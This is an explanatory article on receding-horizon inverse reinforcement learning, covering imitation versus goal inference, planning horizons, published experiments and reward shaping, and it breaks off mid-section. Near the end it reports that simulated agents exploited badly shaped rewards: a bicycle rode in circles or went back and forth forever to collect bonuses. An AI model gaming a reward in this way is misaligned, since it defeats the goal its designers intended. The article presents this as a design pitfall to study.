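# Receding-horizon inverse reinforcement learning and the range between imitation and intention learning

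## What is the difference between copying behaviour and inferring a goal?

Receding-horizon inverse reinforcement learning teaches an artificial agent by demonstration. The agent observes a demonstrator, usually a person, and searches for a reward function (a numerical score for each step) that would lead a planner with limited foresight to behave the same way. MacGlashan and Littman (2015) introduced the method in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* as a bridge between two older approaches. Imitation learning trains a direct mapping from states to actions, while intention learning infers the reward that motivated the demonstrations and then plans with it. The number of steps the planner looks ahead determines how much of each the learner does.

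Suppose a driver takes the same route to work every day, and two learners each have a year of the driver's GPS records. The first learner copies behaviour, so it has learned which way the driver turns at each junction on the route. The second has inferred a goal, such as keeping travel time short while avoiding some difficult left turns. Both make the same predictions until a road on the route closes. The turn that the first learner would copy at the junction before the closure is then unavailable, and it has no examples for streets off the route. The second learner removes the closed road from its map and plans again with the same reward, which produces a detour the driver never demonstrated.

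The detour may still be wrong. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) list several reasons why a driver might appear to avoid a tolled road. The driver may dislike the toll, have a school deadline to meet or not know about the road, or the GPS record may have a gap. An unrestricted reward can represent all of these as preferences, and a planner will repeat any resulting mistake in every new route.

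*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) compared the two approaches on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. The copying models counted which way drivers had gone at each intersection. The paper's own model learned costs for features such as road type, speed and turns, then used them to evaluate whole paths to the destination. On withheld trips, the copying model's predicted routes matched about 62% of the distance driven, against 82.6% for the cost model. The best copying model predicted the next turn correctly 86.2% of the time, against 91.0% for the cost model without traffic or time-of-day data. A copying model can therefore predict single turns nearly as well as a cost model and still predict whole routes poorly. The route comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of learning costs, because only the cost model had traffic and time-of-day data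 there, and because counts predict poorly at intersections with few past trips.

### States, actions and values

The standard description of such problems is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Each such step has a reward $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) treats each road link as a state and each turn as an action, so a given turn from a link always leads to the same next link.

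A road closure changes which actions are available but not the reward. Tran and colleagues insist on separating the two because a large negative reward for the closed road would wrongly leave an impossible action available.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It may name one action per state, $\pi(s)$, or give probabilities, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The best policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards,

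$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight per step on later reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward 20 steps away counts for about 12% of its face value, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ for about 82%.

The state value $V^*(s)$ is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ if it acts optimally from there on:

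$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right].$$

The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ fixes the first action and assumes optimal behaviour afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right].$$

It follows that $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$, and an optimal agent picks the action with the highest $Q^*$. If the reward is minus the travel time and $\gamma = 1$, then $V^*$ at a junction is minus the time of the fastest remaining route, and $Q^*$ for a left turn is minus the time of the fastest route that begins with that turn. An agent that already has $Q^*$ can act well without planning, because $Q^*$ already accounts for each action's consequences. But $Q^*$ is specific to one destination and one road map. If either changes, the agent needs the reward to compute $Q^*$ again.

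### Copying as classification

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, turns each moment of a demonstration into a labelled example. The input is a list of state features $\phi(s)$, the label is the action the demonstrator took, and any off-the-shelf classifier can learn the mapping. MacGlashan and Littman used decision trees and logistic regression. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a well-known early case, Dean Pomerleau's self-driving vehicle, in which a small neural network mapped coarse camera images to steering angles.

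The classifier does not use the transition probabilities. It connects what a junction looks like with what the driver did there, and has no representation of where each turn leads. It therefore takes little compute to run, but in an unfamiliar state it can rely only on that state's resemblance to familiar ones.

### Inferring a goal by maximum likelihood

Intention learning usually takes the form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They sought the reward because they considered it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

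Route-finding illustrates how rewards can describe a task more succinctly than actions. Barnes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* that a table of rewards needs on the order of $|S||A|$ entries whatever the destination, while a table of actions covering every destination needs on the order of $|S|^2|A|$. Their road graph has 200 million states, so the table of actions would be too large to store.

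The difficulty is that the data do not single out one reward. As Bagnell notes, infinitely many reward functions generally lead to the same behaviour. (A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it "explains" any demonstration.) People are also not perfectly consistent, and a theory on which the driver always takes the best route fails the first time the driver does not. A common answer to the inconsistency is to assume that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, but not always. The Boltzmann policy, also called softmax, expresses this:

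$$\pi_R(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q$ is the action value under the candidate reward $R$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how closely choices track value. At $\beta = 0$ the policy picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a policy that always takes the best action. Suppose that one turn has value $-10$ and the other $-12$, in minutes. The driver takes the faster one 50% of the time at $\beta = 0$, about 73% at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 98% at $\beta = 2$.

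The likelihood of a set of demonstrations $D$ is the probability that this policy assigns to all the observed choices, each in the state where the demonstrator made it:

$$L(D \mid R) = \prod_{\tau \in D} \; \prod_{(s,a) \in \tau} \pi_R(a \mid s),$$

where $\tau$ is one recorded trajectory. IRL in this form looks for the reward that makes $L$ as large as possible, typically by adjusting the reward's parameters in small steps that raise $\log L$.

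If the driver takes the faster of two turns on 8 days out of 10, the likelihood is highest when the policy gives that turn a probability of 0.8. This requires $\beta$ times the difference in value to equal $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The data determine only this product, so the inferred difference is 1.39 units of reward if $\beta = 1$ and 2.77 if $\beta = 0.5$. Tran and colleagues state more generally that analysts can rescale a reward and compensate through the noise level without changing any prediction, so the size of a learned reward means nothing until someone fixes the scale.

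Maximum-entropy IRL, the approach behind the taxi study, also accounts for the noise when computing values. It replaces $\max_a Q(s,a)$ in the state value with a smoothed maximum, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, and keeps the same choice rule.

A classifier that outputs probabilities can maximise a product of the same form as $L$. The two approaches differ in where the probabilities come from. A classifier may attach any preference to any pattern of features, while IRL must derive every preference from a reward, through a planner that uses the transition probabilities. MacGlashan and Littman call this restriction a "decision-making bias". It helps on the day of the closure if the driver plans and the learner models that planning correctly.

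### Planning a few steps at a time

Computing $V^*$ exactly can cost too much in a large problem. A cheaper planner adds up reward over the next $h$ steps only. Its values follow from a recursion that starts at zero, $V^0(s) = 0$, and works outward one step at a time:

$$Q^h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{h-1}(s')\right], \qquad V^h(s) = \max_a Q^h(s,a).$$

With $h = 1$, the planner counts only the immediate reward. With $h = 2$, it adds the best reward available one step later, and so on.

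A receding-horizon controller computes $Q^h$ in its current state, takes the best action, and then plans $h$ steps ahead again from the new state. Its horizon moves one step further away with every step it takes, hence the name. An agent that makes one plan of $h$ steps and carries it out behaves differently, because it has only $h-1$ steps left after its first move. Robots often replan in a similar way to the receding-horizon controller. Bagnell describes Crusher, an off-road vehicle that executed a small part of its current plan, updated its map from its sensors, and planned again.

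A controller with a short horizon $h$ can't take distant rewards into account. Suppose that the only reward is for arriving at work, 12 junctions away, and $h = 3$. For the first nine junctions, every turn has zero value, so the controller has no basis for choosing. It can do better only if there are also intermediate rewards, such as "shaping" terms that favour progress towards the goal. Tree-search RHIRL, the 2015 method, relies on the learner to find these intermediate rewards itself.

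### What "horizon" can mean

Writers on this subject use "horizon" for several quantities. Task length, $T$, is the number of steps in an episode, which is 12 for the commute above. Lookahead, $h$, is the number of future steps over which the planner adds up reward. A driver can complete a 12-step trip with a lookahead of 3.

Task length affects how many mistakes a policy that copies behaviour makes, even though the policy does not look ahead. Bagnell explains that a classifier with error rate $\varepsilon$ on the demonstrator's own states can make on the order of $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over a task of $T$ steps, because one wrong action leads to unfamiliar states, where it makes more. He adds that $T$ should stand for how long a mistake can propagate, which he calls the "effective time horizon".

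The discount factor limits foresight in a similar way to a fixed number of planning steps. A common rule of thumb converts it into about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which gives 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) analyses discount factors and argues that the findings apply equally to a planning horizon, since both determine how much future reward counts.

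Treating a short horizon like heavy discounting is a reasonable guide to tendencies, but the two are not interchangeable in every case. A planner ignores all rewards beyond its horizon, whereas discounting reduces the value of later rewards gradually. For example, if the choice is between a reward of 5 now and a reward of 100 on the fifth step, an undiscounted planner with $h = 3$ takes the 5, however large the later reward is. A planner with unlimited lookahead and $\gamma = 0.5$ values the later reward at 6.25 and waits for it.

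Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), the Google Maps method, uses yet another kind of horizon, $H$. Barnes and colleagues model a traveller who chooses with some randomness for the first $H$ steps, then use a shortest-path planner, which needs less computation, for the rest of the route. Reward from the whole route therefore counts even at $H = 0$, whereas the recursion above ignores reward beyond step $h$.

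Any of these limits on foresight can apply to the demonstrator or to the learner's model of the demonstrator. Nobody observes the demonstrator's actual horizon directly. The learner assumes a horizon for the demonstrator when it computes $\pi_R$, and this may be longer or shorter than the actual one. Xu and colleagues write $\gamma_0$ for the demonstrator's discount factor and $\hat\gamma$ for the learner's. They call $\hat\gamma$ the "effective" discount factor, which is a different use of the word from Bagnell's.

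The planner that uses the learned reward also has a horizon. Xu and colleagues use $\hat\gamma$ here too, but this horizon need not match the one used in learning. In Google Maps, Barnes and colleagues train with a chosen $H$, store the resulting reward for every edge of the road graph, and answer each request with a fast search for the highest-reward path to the destination. The reward is therefore fitted to the demonstrations under one planner and used by another.

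### Fidelity and generalization

Fidelity is how closely the learned policy matches the demonstrator in states like those in the demonstrations. Researchers usually test it by withholding some demonstrations and comparing the policy's predictions with them. Barnes and colleagues report the average negative log-likelihood of the withheld routes (lower is better), the share of routes the model reproduces exactly, and the overlap between predicted and actual road segments.

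Exact-match accuracy and negative log-likelihood can disagree badly. For driving, two versions of RHIP with different reward models reproduced 49.3% and 50.3% of routes exactly, but their negative log-likelihoods were 26.7 and 2.9. The first version gave far too little probability to many of the routes people took, which barely affects the number of exact matches.

Generalization is how well the learned policy serves the demonstrator's goal when the starting point, the goal or the dynamics change. Withheld trips are a weak test of it. Tran and colleagues warn that when analysts split trips at random, the same travellers, destinations and nearby links appear in both the training and test sets. MacGlashan and Littman instead started their agent in positions that no demonstration had covered, and in one test moved the goal.

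When the true reward is known, as in a simulation, a stricter measure is possible. Xu and colleagues compute the value of the demonstrator's policy and of the learned policy in every state, both under the true reward and $\gamma_0$, and take the largest gap between the two. A learner that is right only in commonly visited states cannot do well on this measure.

Predictions about real road closures are harder to score. Zhao and Liang closed one link in their model of Shanghai's roads and used their trained models to predict new routes. They had no record of what drivers would have done, so they could say only that the predictions looked sensible. Tran and colleagues recommend fitting a model before a real change, then comparing its predictions with what people do afterwards, without refitting the model.

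Even that comparison doesn't quite measure how well a learner serves the commuter's goal. Suppose the commuter meets the closure, takes the first side street that looks promising, and loses ten minutes. A learner that plans the whole detour predicts this behaviour less accurately, even though it serves the commuter's goal better.

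## How does the planning horizon turn one kind of learning into the other?

Copying and goal inference can both score each available action and turn the scores into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. Because they share this form, a designer can combine them in a single model.

### An earlier mixture

*Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues, 2009) combined the two approaches by adding their scores, six years before tree-search RHIRL. The aim was to keep down the number of states, which can grow very quickly in planning because each state has to contain everything that affects the choice. In the paper's model of taxi drivers, recording only the driver's last decision gave about 316,000 states, while recording the last five gave more than 23 million. A classifier can take in the same history as a few extra features, with little added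 computation.

Their model gives each action $a$, after observation $o$, an "energy", and actions with lower energy are more likely:

$$\tilde{E}(o,a) = w_v^\top f_v(o,a) + Q^*_M(o,a), \qquad p(a \mid o) \propto e^{-\tilde{E}(o,a)}.$$

The first term is a weighted sum of features, as in a classifier. In the second term, $Q^*_M$ is the cost of taking the action and then following the cheapest path to the goal in a small MDP, $M$. Because it is a cost, its sign is opposite to that of the action values used so far. The learner fits the feature weights $w_v$ and the path costs together by maximum likelihood, so the data determine the balance between the two terms. The model only plans when $w_v = 0$ and becomes an ordinary classifier when all path costs are zero.

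For the taxi drivers, the classifier's features recorded whether the driver had already used a road segment on this trip and whether it led back to an intersection already passed. On more than 55,000 withheld turns, these features raised the share of correct predictions from 88.8% to 90.8%. Giving every road segment its own cost instead raised it to 89.9%, and doing both raised it to 91.9%. Ratliff and colleagues also predicted how people walk through an office, using 20 recorded paths for training and 20 for testing. Features for the angle between successive movements improved the fit, since people rarely change direction sharply and a state made up only of position can't represent that.

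This mixture does not reduce the planning within $M$, because the planner still has to find the optimal path all the way to the goal. Tree-search RHIRL instead uses a single source of scores and limits how far ahead it searches.

### Fitting a reward to a planner with limited foresight

MacGlashan and Littman replace the action values in the Boltzmann policy with values for $h$ steps:

$$\pi^h_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^h_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^h_\theta(s,a')}}.$$

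Here $\theta$ denotes the reward parameters, which in the experiments are weights on state features. The designer fixes $\beta$ in advance. The likelihood otherwise has the same form as in ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL.

The learner improves $\theta$ in small steps that raise the log-likelihood, a procedure called gradient ascent. One demonstrated action $a$ in state $s$ contributes

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi^h_\theta(a \mid s) = \beta\left[\nabla_\theta Q^h_\theta(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi^h_\theta(a' \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta Q^h_\theta(s,a')\right].$$

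The bracket compares the demonstrated action with the average action under the current policy. If the demonstrated action leads to more of some feature than average, the weight on that feature goes up.

The horizon determines which consequences enter this comparison. Suppose a driver turns right at a junction. The road on the right has one traffic light, and the road after it has none. The road on the left has no lights, but every road after it has two. The reward has one weight, $\theta$, on the number of lights. This weight starts at zero, so each turn initially has a probability of one half.

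With $h = 1$, the learner counts one light for the right turn and none for the left. The gradient is $\beta(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) = \tfrac{\beta}{2}$, so the learner raises $\theta$, as if the driver liked traffic lights. With $h = 2$ and no discounting, it counts one light for the right turn and two for the left. The gradient is $\beta(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}) = -\tfrac{\beta}{2}$, so the learner lowers $\theta$, as if the same turn showed that the driver disliked traffic lights.

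One obstacle remains. The state value takes a maximum over actions, and a maximum has no gradient at points where two actions tie. MacGlashan and Littman borrow a solution from Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, whose maximum-likelihood algorithm they adapt. It replaces the maximum with an average, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action:

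$$\hat V^h(s) = \sum_a \pi^h_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat Q^h(s,a).$$

This is the average value an agent with Boltzmann noise would get. For two turns worth $-10$ and $-12$, it is $-10.54$ at $\beta = 0.5$ and $-10.04$ at $\beta = 2$, while the true maximum is $-10$.

The algorithm computes the value and its gradient together, with a recursive search from each demonstrated state:

1. If $h = 0$, return a value of zero and a gradient of zero.
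2. Otherwise, list the states that could follow each action, and run the same procedure on each of them with $h - 1$.
3. For each action, average the reward plus the discounted value of the next state over the transition probabilities. This gives $\hat Q^h(s,a)$. Average the gradients in the same way.
4. Compute the action probabilities from $\hat Q^h$, then the softened value $\hat V^h(s)$ and its gradient, $\sum_a \left[\pi^h_\theta \nabla_\theta \hat Q^h + \hat Q^h \nabla_\theta \pi^h_\theta\right]$.

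The gradient in the last step has two parts because a change in the reward changes both what each later action is worth and which later actions the modelled demonstrator would take.

The learner has to repeat the search with the new reward after every gradient step. MacGlashan and Littman used only 10 or 15 steps in their experiments. They released the code in BURLAP, an open-source planning library.

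Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give an example of using likelihood to choose between explanations of a demonstration. In a 5 × 5 grid with puddles, a single demonstration takes a shortest path to the goal and stays dry. The algorithm infers an aversion to puddles because giving them a lower reward than dry ground makes the wet alternatives less likely and the demonstrated path more likely. A demonstrator who didn't care about puddles could still have picked this path by chance from several equally short ones.

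### What each extra step costs

If there are $k$ actions and each can lead to $b$ different states, a full search to depth $h$ ends in $(kb)^h$ branches. In a grid with four moves and no randomness, that is 4,096 branches at $h = 6$ and about $10^{27}$ at $h = 45$.

Many of these branches pass through the same states. MacGlashan and Littman note that the search can store its result for each pair of state and remaining depth and reuse it. A grid of 30 × 30 cells has 900 states, so even at $h = 45$ there are at most 40,500 results to compute. Storage helps much less when the state consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed, because the search rarely reaches exactly the same state twice.

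Randomness makes planning harder because an action may have a very large or infinite number of possible outcomes. The recommended method for such problems comes from Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. Their planner draws $C$ sample outcomes for each action from a simulator and ignores the rest. A small sample can miss many possible outcomes and still give a good estimate of the average value, which is enough for planning. With $k$ actions and a search of depth $H$, the computation is on the order of $(kC)^H$, however many states the problem has. A fixed short horizon can therefore limit planning time even as the task becomes more complex.

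Exponential growth in planning time with the horizon is hard to avoid. Kearns and colleagues describe a tree of depth $H$ in which every step is a choice between two branches and one randomly chosen end point has a reward. A planner that can only query a simulator needs on the order of $2^H$ queries to find it. They can reduce the running time to roughly its square root by taking fewer samples at deeper levels, but it stays exponential.

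Tree-search RHIRL can work without such a deep search if its features let it place intermediate rewards on the way to the goal.

### The two ends of the range

With an infinite horizon, the problem becomes standard IRL. The softened value complicates this slightly because it can fall when one of the options improves, which a true maximum can never do. For the earlier turns worth $-10$ and $-12$, with $\beta = 2$, improving the slower turn to $-11$ lowers the softened value from $-10.04$ to $-10.12$, because the modelled driver now takes the slower turn more often.

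Over an infinite horizon, this oddity can leave the values undetermined. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did not know whether the calculation would always converge, and in practice stopped after 100 rounds. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, later found a problem with two states and two actions in which two different sets of values both satisfy the equations. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) proves that the values converge to the optimal ones if $\beta$ grows without limit during the calculation. A finite search always gives one answer because it starts from zero and stops after $h$ steps.

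The other end of the range needs a special rule. By definition $V^0(s) = 0$ in every state, so a planner with $h = 0$ has no reason to prefer any action and chooses at random. Every demonstration then has the same likelihood under every reward, and there is nothing to learn. MacGlashan and Littman therefore treat $h = 0$ separately. They let the reward score actions directly, with a separate copy of the feature weights for each action:

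$$\pi^0_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_a^\top \phi(s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\theta_{a'}^\top \phi(s)}}.$$

This is multiclass logistic regression, a standard classifier. It uses no transition probabilities and no planning, so it is imitation learning. The range therefore reaches imitation through a substitution at $h = 0$, not through the recursion itself.

With one step of lookahead ($h = 1$), the action value is $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)R(s,a,s')$, the expected immediate reward. This reward depends on the next state, so the learner must use the transition probabilities to predict that state. If the reward depended only on the current state and action, the action value would equal $R(s,a)$, and the learner would be the same classifier as at $h = 0$.

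The number of weights also changes. With ten features and four actions, a learner fits 40 weights when $h = 0$ and ten when $h = 1$.

### Three experiments

MacGlashan and Littman tested the method on a navigation task, a car in a valley and a lunar lander, giving the learner very few demonstrations. For comparison, they trained two ordinary classifiers, a decision tree called J48 and logistic regression. They report only the better classifier for each task, which was logistic regression for the lunar lander and J48 for the other two.

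**Navigation.** The agent moves north, south, east or west on a 30 × 30 grid. Cells are either empty or one of five colours. The reward is 1 for blue cells (the goal), $-10$ for red, green and purple cells (the obstacles) and 0 for the rest. The demonstrator followed optimal paths for this reward, and the learner saw four of them. In two tests the learner started from a new place, and in the third the goal had moved. The table lists how many obstacles the agent hit on its way to the goal, or F if it never arrived.

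| Learner | New start 1 | New start 2 | Moved goal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J48 | 1 | 4 | F | 0.27 s |
| RHIRL, $h = 0$ | F | F | F | 0.40 s |
| RHIRL, $h = 1$ | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| RHIRL, $h = 6$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| RHIRL, $h = 45$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

Every learner with some lookahead reached the goal in all three tests, and those with longer horizons generally hit fewer obstacles. The setting $h = 45$ represented standard IRL, since the planner could then plan as far as the goal. At $h = 6$ it usually could not, but the learned reward rose gradually towards the goal and so guided the agent there.

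Reaching the goal is a generous measure of success in this task because it ignores collisions. Under the demonstrator's reward, reaching the goal after two collisions scores $1 - 20 = -19$ before discounting, which is worse than the 0 an agent would score by wandering through empty cells forever. The learners with $h = 1$ and $h = 6$ learned the demonstrator's goal much better than they learned how strongly the demonstrator wanted to avoid obstacles.

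In the mountain car task, a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. It can't drive straight up the front slope, so it has to reverse up the back slope first to gain momentum. The learner saw one demonstration, and the test always began at the bottom of the valley. In the "good" demonstration, the car started halfway up the front slope, rolled back to the other side and then drove out. In the "bad" one, it started at the top of the back slope and drove forward all the way, so the learner never saw the car reverse. The table gives the number of steps the car took to get out.

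| Learner | Good demonstration | Bad demonstration | Training time (good / bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J48 | 115 | F | 0.32 s / 0.23 s |
| RHIRL, $h = 0$ | 107 | F | 0.47 s / 0.32 s |
| RHIRL, $h = 1$ | 134 | 147 | 0.86 s / 0.74 s |
| RHIRL, $h = 4$ | 139 | 141 | 6.80 s / 4.01 s |

After the good demonstration, looking ahead made the result worse. The copying learner ($h = 0$) needed 107 steps, while the learner with $h = 4$ needed 139, about 30% more. MacGlashan and Littman suggest that the demonstrator reversed too far before driving forward, and that a planner that looked further ahead may have tried to reproduce the whole movement, including the mistake. A copying learner would learn only to accelerate forward on the back slope, and would turn around sooner. They did not test this explanation.

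After the bad demonstration, both copying learners failed and both planners succeeded. The learner with $h = 1$ succeeded without inferring the right goal. Its reward was high on the back slope when the car was slow or moving backwards, because the demonstration had been slowest there, even though the demonstrator had no wish to be on that slope. The car therefore backed up, drove forward, ran out of momentum and backed up again. This time it happened to get high enough to be roughly where the demonstration had started, and it drove out from there because the demonstration covered that situation.

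In the lunar lander task, the agent takes off and lands on a pad. It can use a strong or weak thrust, rotate in either direction, or do nothing. The learner saw two demonstrations, one from very near the pad and one from a medium distance. The "easy" test started between these two points, and the "hard" test started much further away. The table gives the number of steps to land.

| Learner | Easy start | Hard start | Training time |
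|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34 | F | 0.38 s |
| RHIRL, $h = 0$ | F | F | 1.41 s |
| RHIRL, $h = 1$ | 184 | 242 | 1.67 s |
| RHIRL, $h = 3$ | 188 | 115 | 4.15 s |
| RHIRL, $h = 5$ | 57 | 72 | 29.50 s |

Logistic regression was fastest from the easy start because it had almost memorised a demonstration, which it repeated with only two changes: it rotated one step earlier and used one strong thrust in place of a weak one. This did not help from the hard start. The planners landed from both starts, but with $h = 1$ and $h = 3$ the lander spent a long time steadying its vertical speed before it reached the pad. Only the planner with $h = 5$ headed for the pad soon after taking off, and it took about 18 times as long to train as the one with $h = 1$.

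### Does the horizon explain the results?

The three tasks include seven tests, each with one result per learner and no error bars. One author provided the demonstrations for the car and the lander, and a different demonstration might well have changed the learners' ranking. Some learners may also not have reached the best reward for their horizon, given so few gradient steps.

The comparison with the classifiers is closer than the failures of $h = 0$ suggest. With the longest of the short horizons in each task ($h = 6$, 4 and 5), RHIRL did better than the classifier in four tests and worse in three. The classifier did better when the test was close to a demonstration, but it failed completely with the moved goal, the bad demonstration and the hard start. The main argument for a short horizon is therefore that it avoids complete failure in unfamiliar situations. The experiments measured only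 success at the task, so they provide little evidence about fidelity.

The learners had different features, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the horizon. In the navigation task, the learner with $h = 45$ had only five features, one for each cell colour. The learners with shorter horizons also had the distance to the nearest cell of each colour. The perfect result at $h = 45$ could come from the longer horizon, the simpler reward or both. A fairer test would run every horizon with both sets of features.

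The distance features also help explain why a learner with $h = 1$ could find a goal far beyond its horizon. If the reward falls with distance from blue, the agent only has to check which move brings it closer, even when the goal has been moved. The learner with $h = 0$ had the same features, but knowing that the nearest blue cell is seven steps away does not show which direction it is in. The agent would need the transition probabilities to predict the distance after each move.

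A similar problem affected the lunar lander. RHIRL's features described the lander's position and whether it had touched the ground or landed on the pad, but not its speed or angle, which logistic regression did have. A planner can work without these features because its simulator accounts for speed and angle when it predicts the next position. A copying learner can't, so the failure at $h = 0$ probably has more to do with missing information than with copying itself. In the mountain car task, where the features included speed, $h = 0$ gave the best result after the good demonstration.

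Two studies from 2026 control for some of this. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained several policies with different lookaheads on one shared reward, using recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The policies still behaved differently in both tasks. An adaptive mixture of them predicted people's actions in held-out episodes more accurately than a standard method with an unlimited horizon (64.7% against 54.9% for crossing, and 71.8% against 62.9% for overtaking).

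These gains come from both lookahead and the use of several policies, since a mixture is more flexible than a single policy. Kim and colleagues also give each policy a learned estimate of the value beyond its horizon, whereas tree-search RHIRL counts nothing beyond step $h$. With a short-sighted learner in the 2015 method, the reward has to account for that later value instead.

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares copying with goal inference on identical data. The demonstrator in effect pushes an object along a line, and at every step it replans ten steps ahead. Each learner saw eight states and the actions taken in them. One learner fitted a direct rule from states to actions, and the other inferred the demonstrator's costs. Both then predicted the first action in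 1,000 new states after the demonstrator's horizon had dropped to four or two steps.

| Learner | Mean error, horizon 4 | Mean error, horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rule | 0.70 | 1.86 |
| Inferred costs, treating the data as one long plan | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Inferred costs, with replanning at every step | 0.16 | 0.38 |

In this system the best action is a linear function of the state, so without noise the direct rule would be exactly right as long as the horizon stayed at ten. Inferring the costs helped because the demonstrator's horizon changed and the learner could plan again with the new one. Modeling replanning correctly also helped, though this advantage nearly disappeared when Jin and colleagues added 5% noise to the actions. Their learner was told the new horizon and knew the dynamics exactly, advantages that a learner watching a person would lack.

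MacGlashan and Littman's experiments do not show whether a short horizon can nearly match a long one when planning far ahead requires a lot of computation, which is where a short horizon would be most useful. In the navigation task, training with a long horizon took only eight seconds and gave the best results. For the car and the lander, they considered exact infinite-horizon planning intractable and did not run a long-horizon learner for comparison.

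### Learning without a known model

MacGlashan and Littman acknowledge a limitation of the method, which is that the learner needs the transition probabilities for any horizon above zero. They proposed testing it with a learned approximation of those probabilities, and thought that rewards on state-action pairs might compensate for some of the approximation's errors.

Later methods have relaxed the requirement. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) presents a different algorithm of the same name that uses a simulator as a black box. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) goes further with MPAIL2, a system that learns the transition model on a real robot. MPAIL2 uses demonstrations that don't record the actions. As the robot practises, the system learns a model of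 what its actions do, a reward that separates the demonstrations from its own attempts, and an estimate of value beyond its planning horizon. At every step it samples short plans, evaluates them with all three, acts and plans again.

The researchers also trained a version that acts directly from a learned policy, without the planner, and a copying method that did have the demonstrator's actions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate, in percent, over three training runs. "Best" is the most successful saved version of each system, and "last" is the version at the end of training.

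| Learner | Pushing a block | Picking up and placing | Putting a mug on a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2, best | 100 ± 0 | 82 ± 12 | 55 ± 15 |
| MPAIL2, last | 62 ± 14 | 68 ± 14 | 35 ± 17 |
| Without planner, best | 64 ± 18 | 16 ± 15 | 4 ± 3 |
| Without planner, last | 34 ± 18 | 16 ± 15 | 2 ± 3 |
| Copying | 94 ± 6 | 12 ± 6 | 34 ± 12 |

Planning with a learned model clearly helped. The version without the planner had the same kind of model and reward and practised for as long, but did worse on every task. The comparison with copying is less fair, because MPAIL2 could practise and the copying method could not. Copying still did better than the final version of MPAIL2 at pushing the block, and about as well with the mug. Picking the best saved version requires someone to measure success during or after training, which may not be possible when a robot learns on its own.

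Han and colleagues do not settle whether rewards on states and actions can compensate for a faulty model, as MacGlashan and Littman had hoped. The reward in MPAIL2 scores only the change from one state to the next, and it could not learn to score the demonstrator's actions directly because the demonstrations contain no actions.

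## What does the learned reward mean at each horizon?

A reward learned with a short lookahead seldom describes only what the demonstrator wants, because it must also compensate for what the planner ignores beyond its horizon. A theorem about which changes to a reward leave behaviour unchanged explains how it can do this.

### Changing a reward without changing behaviour

An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which can backfire. Klassen's seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a bicycle that loses 1 on every step and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle does best by going back and forth forever. Similarly, in 1998, a bicycle simulated by Jette Randløv and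 Preben Alstrøm rode in circles because they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

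$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

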